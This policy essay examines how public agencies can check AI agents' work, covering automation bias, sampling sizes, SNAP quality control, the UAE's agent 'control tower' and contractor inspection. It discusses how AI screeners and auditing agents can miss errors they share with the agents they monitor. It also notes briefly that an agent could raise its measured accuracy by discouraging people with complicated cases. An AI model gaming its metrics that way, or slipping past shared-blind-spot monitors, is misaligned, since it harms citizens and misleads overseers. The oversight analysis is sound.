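People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in simulated images of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. A council with a good agent faces a similar problem. As the agent improves, the official who reviews its work gets less practice at finding errors and has less reason to expect them.

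*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates the second effect, though its reviewer was a language model, not a person. When the researchers told the model that 3 per cent of the drafts contained errors, and the true rate was 30 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review. A person may react differently, but an official who has heard that the agent is 97 per cent accurate has the same reason to skip a check.

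An agent can write a fluent explanation for a wrong decision. In several studies that Green reviews, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and in one case even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. A sentence such as "the pattern is consistent with condensation" gives the official a reason to agree but no evidence she can check.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may both increase reliance on a machine's advice. A daily target for the number of files approved therefore undermines the review. A minimum number of overrides causes problems too. Some European guidance treats very frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that the human role is only nominal, so a manager might tell staff to change at least one case in ten. If the agent is wrong in four cases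 out of 100, a reviewer who meets that target must wrongly change at least six correct decisions, even if she finds every real error.

When an agent both selects the records and suggests the answer, an official who reads only the file sees a consistent account and has no independent evidence to check it against. In *Counting the Bandages*, the reviewing model caught 89 per cent of planted errors in which a figure from another company left a visible duplicate in the draft, and between 44 and 67 per cent of the other kinds. If a note about asthma were missing from the damp file, the file would contain no similar sign of the error.

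**Penalties for disagreeing.** If an official has to write a justification and find a supervisor each time she overrides the agent, agreeing is easier, whatever she thinks. The Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores even though overrides needed a supervisor's approval, so such a rule doesn't always stop people from disagreeing. But the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed (only 13, all volunteers) saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Having to explain a decision can also help, because social accountability has reduced automation bias in some experiments. A fair rule would require a short reason for overrides and for a sample of agreements, so that neither choice takes the official more time.

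### Which remedies help?

**Judging before seeing the agent's answer.** Green considers this one of the more promising ideas, and cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they first recorded a preliminary decision. It directly addresses the problem of fluent explanations, because the official forms a view before reading one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI that was usually but not always right. It found that people were difficult to help once they had seen the AI's answer, which is another reason to try having them judge first.

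The drawback is that the official repeats part of the agent's work. A council could limit this to the most important decision. The official would read the tenant's message and look at the photographs, choose a priority, and only then see the agent's suggestion. If the two differed, the case would go to a colleague. This check wouldn't help with records the agent failed to find, so the official would also need to run some searches herself.

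**Planted test cases.** An agency can add files with known errors to a reviewer's queue and count how many she finds. This gives a detection rate, which live cases rarely provide, and means she encounters errors more often. *Looks Fine to Me* offers tentative evidence that this might also keep people alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Across all silent defects, the fix rate was no higher after a visible failure than before one.

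Quick feedback may be more useful than the surprise. Participants saw their results after the first round, and the detection rate then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice could explain some of the rise, since there was no comparison group without feedback. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and *Counting the Bandages* warns that they can make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Testers tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, such as a wrong address, but the agent may make mistakes that nobody has thought of. The council should build its test files from errors found through audits and complaints, keep those files away from contractors and real tenants, and use the results to improve the process before using them to judge staff.

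**More time per case.** Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include time spent fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would double the detection rate. More careful checking may have helped too. People rated themselves as more thorough than usual on the tasks where they caught the defect, and they spent a larger share of those tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading. Managers who measure activity would struggle to tell a reviewer who is thinking from one who has stopped work. A council could test whether extra time helps by giving randomly chosen files a longer time allowance and comparing how many planted errors reviewers find in each group.

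**Warnings, training and explanations** are the cheapest remedies and have the weakest evidence behind them. The explicit warning about discrimination made no difference in the Joint Research Centre study. Green cites evidence that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and that showing people more of a model's workings can make them worse at spotting its mistakes. The EU's AI Act nevertheless relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias. A council would probably gain more by changing what the official sees, for example by removing the agent's confidence rating and replacing its explanation with links to the records behind each claim. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study of AI code reviewers in which removing misleading information restored detection but warning about it did not, although people may not respond in the same way.

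Clear rules about when to override might help more than general training, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study asked for such rules. In the damp service, a rule could require an official to raise the priority if a child sleeps in the room, whatever the agent suggests, and allow them to lower it only if a named record supports doing so.

### Who can stop the system?

Authority to stop the agent is the hardest remedy to assess, because neither *Looks Fine to Me* nor the Joint Research Centre study gave reviewers that power. This authority matters most for repeated mistakes, such as the misread "damp patch", because correcting one file doesn't stop the agent from making the same mistake in the next.

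Interviews in Germany suggest that agencies' strongest oversight powers apply too early to catch errors made once a system is in use. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six officials from six agencies, three federal, two state and one municipal. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could veto a digital project. They became involved when a project changed, for example when it added a feature, used a new kind of data or moved from trial to internal use. The officials did not generally regard oversight as continuing after approval. Only one described a body with formal authority specifically over AI.

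This schedule suits ordinary software, which mostly behaves the same way until somebody changes it. But an agent can receive a new kind of message on any day, even when there has been no project event. Some interviewees also said they narrowed their projects in advance to avoid trouble with the compliance units, so those units may not see the full plan even at the start.

Schmitz and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to the departments that use the agent, while keeping some of it central. But the staff they interviewed in those departments already had heavy workloads and saw overseeing imperfect digital tools as another burden. If the council gives them this duty, it has to take other work away.

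Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that six interviews can't establish what is normal in Germany, let alone elsewhere. All six interviewees had attended a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most officials. The interviews were also about digital projects in general, because few of the agencies had specific arrangements for AI. The interviews are useful mainly because they describe a gap that other agencies can look for in their own procedures.

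In the damp service, any reviewer should be able to pause one type of action, such as lowering priorities, without asking the team that bought the agent. A council could also make the pause automatic when several reviewers correct the same kind of mistake within a week. As with the stop switch, pausing works only if enough officials are available to take over the cases.

### Do reviewers keep their skill?

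If agents do the routine cases, officials will spend less time deciding cases and more time approving the agents' decisions. Bainbridge warned that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken the skills that people need when the machine fails. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty" from generating everything with AI, but the experiment was too short to test that impression.

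In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations that doctors did without the AI, before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The most likely explanation is that doctors who had become used to the AI's prompts searched less well without them.

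The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the second. It covered about 1,400 examinations over six months, so it can't show whether the doctors' skill would later have recovered or fallen further.

The direction of the finding probably carries over to public administration better than its size. During a colonoscopy, a doctor has only seconds to notice something on a moving picture. A housing official has time to reread a message, ring the tenant or ask a colleague, and some of what she knows is written down in guidance. But she also relies on habits she can learn only through casework, such as knowing that one tenant may say "a bit of mould" about something another would call an emergency. There seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of housing or benefits officials, so an agency can't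 yet say how fast those habits fade.

New staff could be a greater problem than experienced ones. An experienced official might lose some skill, but a recruit who starts by approving an agent's files may never learn what a well-decided case looks like. Beginners' weak results in *Looks Fine to Me* are consistent with this. Sending recruits only the difficult cases wouldn't solve the problem, because they would see few ordinary cases for comparison.

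A council could keep some routine work for people. If officials decided one case in 20 from the tenant's original message, with no file or suggestion from the agent, they would stay in practice and recruits could learn beside them. The council would also see how often officials and the agent disagree, and could ask a surveyor to settle those cases. It should test its officials in this way before it introduces the agent, or it will have nothing to compare their later performance with.

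## How much of the agents' work needs checking?

A council might be able to have officials decide one case in 20 without the agent. Software handled almost 2.9 million calls a month on the US Social Security phone line in fiscal 2025, and one in 20 of those would be about 145,000 calls. If agents took over a service of that size, nobody would read most of their work, so the agency would have to choose carefully what its reviewers look at.

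### The cost of reading everything

If an AI agent handled those 2.9 million contacts and a reviewer needed four minutes to read each one, the reading would take about 193,000 hours a month. Assuming a full-time reviewer has 130 hours a month for files after leave, meetings and training, the agency would need roughly 1,500 reviewers. That is about 30 per cent of the 4,899 staff it had available for the phone line in September 2025.

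Four minutes may also be too little. People in the programming experiment spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found and fixed a silent defect. At that pace, the agency would need about 4,000 reviewers, and they would still miss some errors.

Checking every case therefore makes sense only for steps that warrant approval in advance, such as lowering a tenant's priority. For other steps, the agency can check a sample whose size depends on what it wants to find out.

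### How large a sample?

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the agent makes none, but it does limit how often the agent can be going wrong. If the agent errs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, which gives a simple rule:

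***p* ≈ 3/*n***

If the agency checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that the agent errs in less than 1 per cent of cases. If the true rate were higher, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors less than one time in 20.

By the same formula, an agency has to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 cases, assuming reviewers recognize every such error. If they notice only half, the agency has to check about 6,000 cases, and at the 39 per cent detection rate from the programming experiment, it has to check about 7,700.

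| Random cases checked, no error found | Reading time at four minutes each | Upper bound if reviewers notice every error | Upper bound if they notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 hours | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 20 hours | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 67 hours | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 200 hours | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The number of contacts that need checking hardly depends on the size of the service. A random sample of 3,000 measures the agent's error rate about as precisely for 2.9 million contacts as for 100,000, and two reviewers could read that sample in a month. Small services find it harder to check enough cases. A council that receives 5,000 damp reports a year and checks one in fifty will look at 100 of them. Even if the agent handled all 100 correctly, it could still have mishandled 150 reports that year. Councils that use the same agent could pool their samples, although the results would be less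 useful if each council had set the agent up differently.

The sample's results also apply only to the version of the agent that produced those cases. If the developer replaces the underlying model in June, a clean sample from the spring provides little assurance about the agent's work in July. The council should check more cases after every change to the model, the instructions or the policy documents, and fewer once the results are stable.

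As in the tests before launch, small groups need their own samples. If 2 per cent of tenants write in a particular language, a random sample of 3,000 messages will include about 60 of theirs. Even if the agent handled all 60 correctly, its error rate for that group could be as high as 5 per cent. To lower this bound to 1 per cent, the council needs to check 300 of the group's messages and find no errors, however many it has checked from everybody else. When it calculates an overall error rate, it has to weight each group by its true share of messages, because the extra cases would otherwise distort the result.

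Rare but serious cases need the same treatment. If most messages to a repairs line are about appointment times, an agent could have a low overall error rate and still miss a third of emergencies. A council with only 100 real emergencies a year should review all of them, along with a separate sample of the reports the agent did not treat as emergencies.

### Looking where errors are likely

Reviewers who want to correct as many mistakes as possible should check the cases most likely to be wrong rather than a random sample. Suppose a council's agent handles 100,000 cases and gets 4,000 wrong. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about 200 of the errors. If the council instead checked 5,000 cases with warning signs, such as repeat reports or messages in a second language, and 30 per cent of them were wrong, it would find 1,500 errors.

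However, that 30 per cent depends on how well the council chose the cases, so it is not the agent's error rate. If the council improved its list of warning signs, the share of errors among the chosen cases would rise even though the agent hadn't changed. A manager who saw the figure go from 20 to 30 per cent couldn't tell whether the agent had got worse or the council had got better at choosing cases.

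The council can get both benefits by also reviewing a random sample of the cases it did not select. In this example, the other 95,000 cases contain 2,500 errors, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 26. Scaling that up to all 95,000 gives roughly 2,500 errors, and adding the 1,500 found in the selected cases brings the estimated error rate back to about 4 per cent. The council would find few errors in the extra 1,000 reviews, but without them it would not know about the 2,500 it had missed.

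A selection model can also miss errors because of gaps in its training data. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates Initial Observations from Modeling Public QC Data* (2026) uses records from 2017 to 2023 to identify which kinds of food-benefit cases tend to contain payment errors. The public records include errors only for households that were still eligible, so a model trained on them could not learn to identify households that should have received nothing. Complaint records have a similar gap.

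Being selected for checking can also affect the citizen. In SNAP, a state that finds an overpayment must recover the money. If a selection model picks one group more often than another, that group will repay more, even if the two groups have the same error rate.

### Using AI to screen transcripts

A second AI model could read every transcript and pass suspicious ones to a person. If the agent mishandles 1 per cent of the 2.9 million monthly contacts, it will make 29,000 errors. If the second model flags 80 per cent of those errors, the rate assumed in the last section's SNAP simulation, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct contacts, reviewers will receive about 81,000 flags a month. At four minutes each, the flags would occupy 41 reviewers, compared with 1,500 for checking every contact.

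Only 29 per cent of the flags would be real errors, but that is far more than the 1 per cent a reviewer would find in a random sample. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers may also catch a larger share of them when checking flagged work.

Reviewers who look only at flagged contacts cannot tell whether the screener catches 80 per cent, because they can count its false alarms but not its misses. The screener is most likely to miss errors that it shares with the agent. If both use a policy document with an outdated deadline, the agent will promise a visit in six weeks and the screener will confirm that six weeks is correct. They can also share an error if they use the same model and both take "gone furry" to mean a dirty wall. In either case, their agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

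To find shared errors, people have to check a random sample of the contacts that the screener passed. If the screener catches 80 per cent of errors, a sample of 3,000 will contain about six mistakes. If reviewers find 30, the screener has missed about 28,000 errors in total, nearly five times as many as the agency thought. These reviewers should work from the law, the tenant's own words and the original records, because they will repeat the screener's mistake if they use the same outdated document.

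A screener from a different developer would probably share fewer errors with the agent, though models trained on similar text may still misunderstand the same phrases. The agency should also give the screener access to the records and check that it uses them, because a transcript can't show what was in a file the agent never opened.

### SNAP's quality control

SNAP has checked random samples of its decisions for decades. Those decisions are mostly the work of people and conventional software, but checking AI agents involves the same problem of measuring errors among millions of cases. FRAC (2026) traces the system to the Food Stamp Act of 1977 and describes the Act as creating a diagnostic tool rather than a punishment.

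Each state reviews a random sample of households every month. Together the states check about 50,000 cases a year, and the federal government rechecks about half of them, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. USDA then combines both sets of results statistically to estimate each state's error rate. A state with 60,000 or more households can review as few as 1,020 cases a year under federal regulations (eCFR), and this minimum is the same for a state with two million households, for the reason given above.

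These reviews are much more thorough than reading a transcript. A reviewer interviews the household, checks its circumstances with other sources and recalculates the benefit. If this took three hours a case, 1,000 reviews would take two people about a year. Interviews are also important for checking agents' work, because a transcript won't show that a tenant misunderstood the question or gave up before mentioning the ceiling.

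USDA (2026) announced in June that the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025, the latest available, was 10.62 per cent. Overpayments and underpayments together came to $10.1 billion. This rate can't be compared directly with the share of cases an agent gets wrong, because it measures a share of money, so one large error counts for more than several small ones. The rate for that year also left out differences of up to $57 a month, the limit given in USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025).

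The rate also leaves out people whom a state wrongly turned away. *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), by APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, notes that it excludes denials, delays and the quality of service. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Administration, states check a separate "negative" sample of households whose benefits they refused, suspended or ended, to see whether the decision was accurate and the procedure correct. An agency using AI agents needs a similar sample, because otherwise an agent could improve its measured accuracy by discouraging people with complicated cases.

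### What happens when errors cost money?

The error rate will soon affect state budgets directly. The federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 most states with an error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay a share. That share will be 5 per cent of benefits for rates from 6 to 8 per cent, 10 per cent for rates from 8 to 10, and 15 per cent above that, according to Ballotpedia. Grocery Dive reports that states can use their fiscal 2025 or 2026 rate for the first year. In *Is This Working?*, Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues estimate that states would together pay an extra $10 billion a year at past error rates.

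Samples of about 1,000 cases are an unreliable basis for such sharp steps. At an error rate of 8 per cent, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points if every case counts equally, and usually more if errors are weighted by dollars. A state that pays $2 billion in benefits would owe $100 million at 7.9 per cent and $200 million at 8.1 per cent, so it could owe an extra $100 million because of which cases happened to be sampled.

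An older penalty, still in force, makes more allowance for chance. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative cost-sharing and quality control*, a state is penalised only if there is a 95 per cent statistical probability, for the second year in a row, that its error rate is too high. USDA also lets the state settle by spending half of the penalty on fixing the causes of its errors.

The new law may also let states with a rate of about 13.34 per cent or more delay payment until fiscal 2030. A state with $1 billion in benefits would owe $150 million a year at 13 per cent but might owe nothing for two years at 13.5 per cent, so a state just below the threshold would have a financial reason to let its rate rise.

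States have manipulated their error rates before, when bonuses as well as penalties depended on them. In a 2015 audit, the USDA Office of Inspector General found that all eight states it examined had used consultants or committees to reduce the errors their reviewers had identified. In one case, a reviewer found that a household had received $164 too much. A consultant suggested averaging its child support over a longer period and asking about childcare costs that the family had never reported, and the recorded error fell to $84. One state sent 53 cases with errors to a committee, which reduced or removed the error in 16 of them and brought the state's reported error rate down from 3.45 to 2.91 per cent.

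These states rechecked only the cases in which a reviewer had found an error. Rechecking can be fair, since the first reviewer may be wrong, but doing it only for these cases removed errors reported by mistake without finding any that reviewers had missed. In seven states, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55 per cent between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 per cent. The federal agency objected that the audit had not documented other possible causes. The inspector general replied that it had found no evidence that better training or systems explained the sudden drops. USDA's own later inquiry found biased practices in 42 of the 53 state and territorial agencies, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*.

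The federal recheck had not prevented this. One likely reason is that a second reviewer may see nothing wrong with a file once someone has added the childcare costs. The inspector general suggested that the federal government or an independent firm do all the reviews. In 1987, an expert panel had recommended that only the federal government do them.

Separating the reviewers completely has a drawback, however. States already complain that federal rules limit contact between their quality control and policy teams, and that federal results arrive too late to act on, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. An agency that uses AI agents could let reviewers decide independently what counts as an error, then send each finding straight to the people who run the agent. It should keep the original files for rechecking, and give a random share of the apparently correct cases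 the same second review as the apparent errors.

### The UAE's control tower

The United Arab Emirates has also tied rewards to a number, in its case a measure of adoption. When the government announced its 50 per cent target for agentic AI in April 2026, it said it would assess ministers, directors general and entities on their ability to make the change and their speed in doing so, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. It also promised to assess performance and impact continuously. Even so, an official under pressure to launch an agent quickly has little reason to look hard for its mistakes.

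The UAE Cabinet approved a first list of services in May. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* groups them into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, but does not name them. Each ministry forms a team that sets its own targets and indicators, and the government plans to train 80,000 employees.

The first four agents began work the same month, and most of them assist staff. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes one for customer service, one that supports procurement teams, one that helps verify data and review taxes, and one that manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems. In June the government announced 90-day sprints in which 50 federal entities would develop more agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track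 for federal Agentic AI project*.

Omar Al Olama, the minister for artificial intelligence, said at a conference in Dubai in October that every federal agent has to connect to an "Agent Control Tower" and that both AI agents and people audit the results (WAM, *The currency of the future is trust*, 2026). According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he also said that the system logs every action and "thought" and that the audit is continuous.

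A single log of all agents could help auditors notice that agents in five ministries had started to make the same mistake, which separate audits might miss. But if an agent takes ten actions in each of 2.9 million contacts, the log grows by 29 million entries a month, so AI will have to do most of the reading. Al Olama did not say how many cases people audit, or how the government chooses them. If the auditing agents share a model or policy documents with the agents they audit, the shared errors could also go undetected in the control tower.

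Al Olama also explained the 50 per cent target. Officials judged that about 70 per cent of services were suitable for some use of AI and ruled out the rest for now. To reach the target, the government will have to convert about five in every seven of those suitable services. Al Olama said that anything affecting life or livelihood was a "red line". It is unclear how that applies to tax audits, which can close a business, unless a person makes every important decision.

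The official announcements describe plans, launches and controls, but report no error rates, audit findings or cases in which the control tower stopped an agent. UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), published in September, describes what an assistant can do for the public and promises human support when needed, but gives no results either. The UAE may have built a good system for checking agents, and publishing the results of even one random sample would help show whether it works.

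### When citizens use agents too

The amount of work to check may grow for reasons an agency does not control, such as AI making it easier for citizens to send requests. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and puts a service under substantial strain. Its definition of an agent includes an ordinary chatbot with web search.

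AI can make dealing with government easier by explaining who qualifies for a benefit, writing the application and chasing the reply. It can also spare people some of the distress of repeated contact. This will lead to more requests, many of them from people who were always entitled to help but had found the process too hard. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, long before chatbots could write such requests, reports rose by 33 per cent.

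Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and found 84 possible cases of AI flooding public bodies with requests, spread across 11 of them. They included a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, demand had changed correspondingly, and officials or another credible source had blamed AI. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

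In 87 per cent of the cases, the main cause was easily generated text, which people then submitted themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear evidence yet of agents navigating government websites alone. They also warn that their method can't show how common flooding is or prove that AI caused it. Only 25 cases include figures for demand over time, and some of the surges they chart began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Officials may also notice an oddly polished letter more readily than a form filled in by an agent.

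A flood of requests affects some checks much more than others. A random sample of 3,000 is just as precise if the number of requests doubles, but prior approvals and flagged cases increase with volume. A 40-page complaint also takes longer to review than a one-paragraph complaint. The kind of request changes too, so the council has to test its agent again on messages that other agents wrote.

Governments can try to reduce demand or increase their capacity. The table shows how the responses that Schmitz and colleagues identify could affect fair access.

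| Response | Speed | Likely effect on fair access |
|---|---|---|
| Fees, request limits, in-person appointments or closing online channels | Fast | Deters people with less money, time or digital skill; also blocks people whom AI would have helped |
| Lower benefits, narrower eligibility or fines for failed claims | Depends on legislation | Takes support from people who need it; fines may frighten off those with uncertain but valid claims |
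| Simpler forms, digital identity and benefits that arrive without an application | Slow, sometimes years | Can make access easier, provided that people without digital identity have another route |
| AI agents that process requests | Small tools are quick to add; wider use faces legal limits | Keeps the service open, but errors or bias may affect some groups more |

Governments responded explicitly to flooding in just over half of the 84 cases, mostly with small measures. They added AI tools in 21 cases, barriers in 14 and minor redesigns in 13. For example, Japanese authorities blocked comments from certain internet addresses, and Australia considered charging again for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether these measures worked. Based on earlier surges, they expect barriers to be effective, and they worry that governments will choose them because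 nothing else is ready in time.

They recommend that governments identify their most exposed services now, connect these to digital identity and clarify which responses are legal. Digital identity needs some care, since governments have used identity checks as a barrier during earlier surges. A digital identity can let an honest applicant skip half the form, but it can exclude someone who has no passport or smartphone.

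In the damp service, a tenant's own agent might send new photographs every morning until the council acts. The council's agent could add each message to the existing case and alert an official only if the message contains something new, such as a hospital visit. Auditors would need to sample the messages it treated as repeats. Limiting the tenant to one report a month would be a poor response, because her son could get worse before she could report again. If AI instead helps hundreds of tenants report mould for the first time, merging messages will not help, because each home will need a visit.

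## How should work by on-site contractors be checked?

When hundreds of tenants report mould, most of their cases will end with a contractor telling the council that the job is done. An AI agent can log exactly when it sent the order, when the firm accepted it and marked it complete, and when the tenant received a message. Every entry could be accurate even if the contractor painted over the mould without repairing the cracked downpipe that caused it.

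A reviewer can check much of an agent's work by comparing it with other records, but someone usually has to inspect a contractor's work directly. For a damp repair, that means looking at the wall, and sometimes at what is behind it. Faults may also take months to show, and if the damp returns the next winter, the council will have paid the bill long before.

### Why contractors cut corners

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), the standard economic account of this problem, starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete. A council can write "replace the downpipe and treat the mould" into a contract, but it can't easily specify how patiently the contractor should look for a second leak.

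In their model, a provider can put effort into cutting costs or into improving quality. Let *e* be the effort spent on cutting costs, *c*(*e*) the saving, and *b*(*e*) the loss of quality that the contract cannot specify. For society as a whole, the right amount of effort is the point at which one more pound of it brings one more pound of saving, after subtracting the extra harm:

***c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1**

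A private contractor keeps the saving and does not bear the harm, so it goes on until

***c*′(*e*) = 1**

Each extra pound spent on finding savings saves less than the one before, but the contractor doesn't pay for the damage those savings cause, so it cuts costs too far. Suppose skipping a step saves £400 and causes £1,500 of damage later. The contractor gains £400, but there is a net loss of £1,100 overall.

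A public employee has less reason to skip the step, because she can't keep the £400. She also has less reason to invent a better way of drying walls, since her employer controls the work and can use her idea without giving her much of the gain. A contractor with a better method can bargain for a share. Hart and colleagues therefore conclude that private firms have stronger incentives both to innovate and to cut costs, and that the incentive to cut costs is typically too strong.

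According to this argument, public employees are the better choice where cutting costs can do serious harm that a contract won't prevent and new ideas matter little, while contractors are better where a contract or competition can control quality, or where innovation is valuable. The paper's main example is prisons, where a private operator can save money by hiring cheaper, less experienced guards. Rubbish collection is easier to check because residents can see whether the lorry came.

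The damp case contains both kinds of work. Replacing a downpipe is as easy to check as rubbish collection, because anyone can see the new pipe. Finding out why the wall is wet is much harder to specify, and a contractor may earn more by stopping at the first plausible cause. A council could reasonably contract out the repair but employ a few surveyors to diagnose difficult cases and check finished work. Whether it needs its own surveyors depends on how much quality it can control through inspection, and Britain's recent insulation schemes are a discouraging example.

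### Britain's home insulation schemes

Under the Energy Company Obligation, Britain's larger energy suppliers pay for work such as insulation, mainly in low-income homes, and recover the cost through everyone's bills. Two schemes, ECO4 and the Great British Insulation Scheme, had improved 304,500 homes by March 2025 at a cost of £4.2 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025). Their contractors were supervised remotely, as contractors might be in a service that combines them with AI agents and human reviewers, though these schemes did not use AI agents.

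At least seven kinds of organisation had some part in making sure the work was good.

| Organisation | Its part | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installer | Fits the insulation and photographs it | Profits from cutting costs |
| Retrofit coordinator | Oversees the project and files the evidence | Often paid, and sometimes employed, by the installer |
| Certification body | Certifies installers and inspects a sample of their work | Had incomplete lists of jobs; installers could switch to another body |
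| TrustMark, a non-profit company | Runs the quality mark, collects records and audits projects | Too few trained auditors; full data analysis only from late 2024 |
| UKAS, the national accreditation body | Checks the certification bodies | Counted their inspections against those incomplete lists |
| Energy supplier | Pays for the work | Had only to check that the firms had TrustMark registration |
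| Ofgem, the energy regulator | Administers the schemes | Had to rely on TrustMark for quality |

The energy department designed these arrangements in 2021 and then had little involvement in them. In November 2022, its officials rated it "very unlikely" that TrustMark would fail to carry out its checks properly. In October 2024, TrustMark warned them that much of the external wall insulation was faulty.

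The first reliable measurement came in summer 2025, when auditors visited a random sample of 758 homes. Of those with external wall insulation, 98 per cent had major defects that needed repair. In 6 per cent, the defects posed an immediate danger, such as too little ventilation for a gas boiler, and in the other 92 per cent they would affect how well the insulation worked. Of the homes with internal wall insulation, 29 per cent had major defects, including 2 per cent where the defects posed an immediate danger. These results suggest that more than 30,000 homes need repairs.

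Immediate dangers were uncommon among these defects, although some press reports wrongly implied that all of them were dangerous in this way. The department told Inside Housing that it was "categorically untrue" that there were widespread health and safety risks, and that most of the homes might simply be less energy efficient than they should be (*Victims of faulty insulation installed through government schemes*). But the National Audit Office says the other major defects often create a risk of damp and mould, which is more serious than a higher heating bill.

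Another possible weakness is that 428 of the 1,186 households the auditors reached refused to take part. People with visible problems may have been keener to let an auditor in. Even if every home that refused had perfect insulation, the rate of problems for external walls would still be about 63 per cent of the homes reached, assuming refusals were equally common for both kinds of insulation.

### Why did nobody notice?

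Too little inspection is part of the explanation. On-site checks declined during the pandemic and never recovered. The standard required certification bodies to inspect only 3 to 7 per cent of each installer's external wall jobs, with higher rates for firms that had done badly before. Installers could stay near the bottom of this range by using several certification bodies or switching between them, so that no single body saw much of their record. Some may also have under-reported how many jobs they did.

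But when nearly every job is bad, even a small sample should reveal it. Three per cent of the roughly 23,000 homes with external wall insulation is about 700 homes. Certification bodies have since found major defects in only about half of the external wall jobs they audited, probably because they look at the insulation while TrustMark looks at the whole house. Even at that rate, 700 inspections would have found major defects in about 350 homes.

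Inspectors therefore could have discovered that something was badly wrong without visiting many more homes, but somebody needed to put the results together and act on them. Until March 2025 the inspecting organisations graded defects differently, so a failure might mean a missing form or a dangerous boiler. TrustMark received more than 30 forms for each project but could not fully analyse its data until late 2024. Nobody asked whether the inspections together were enough to show that most of the work was sound. When the National Audit Office asked the organisations how the whole system was meant to work, nobody could explain it fully.

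An AI agent could have compared the certification bodies' lists with TrustMark's and found the missing jobs, although an ordinary database query could have done the same. It could also have confirmed that all 30 forms were present, but that would have made the system look better than it was.

Other government insulation schemes had better results. The Social Housing Decarbonisation Fund and the Home Upgrade Grant also used private firms and TrustMark's quality system, but similar audits of recent phases found major defects in 12 per cent of external and 10 per cent of internal wall insulation. The government attributes the difference to the councils and housing associations that ran these projects, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026). The councils and housing associations had to audit the work themselves, and the consultancy PwC carried out separate checks.

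This comparison wasn't an experiment, so the homes and firms may have differed, and the second sample included only 188 wall insulation jobs. Even so, a gap between 98 and 12 per cent is hard to explain by chance. Since both groups of schemes used private contractors, the gap suggests that good supervision can prevent much of the harm that the incomplete-contract argument predicts. The supervisor was also often the landlord, who would have to deal with a damp house afterwards.

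The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, recommended that the government go further and allow no more wall insulation under any of its schemes unless someone independent, competent and accountable checked every project. The government disagreed, citing the lower defect rates in schemes run by councils and housing associations. Those rates weaken the case for checking every job in the same way. But one in nine is still a high rate of major defects, and an inspection costs little compared with the £5,000 to £18,000 that TrustMark expects most repairs to faulty external insulation to cost.

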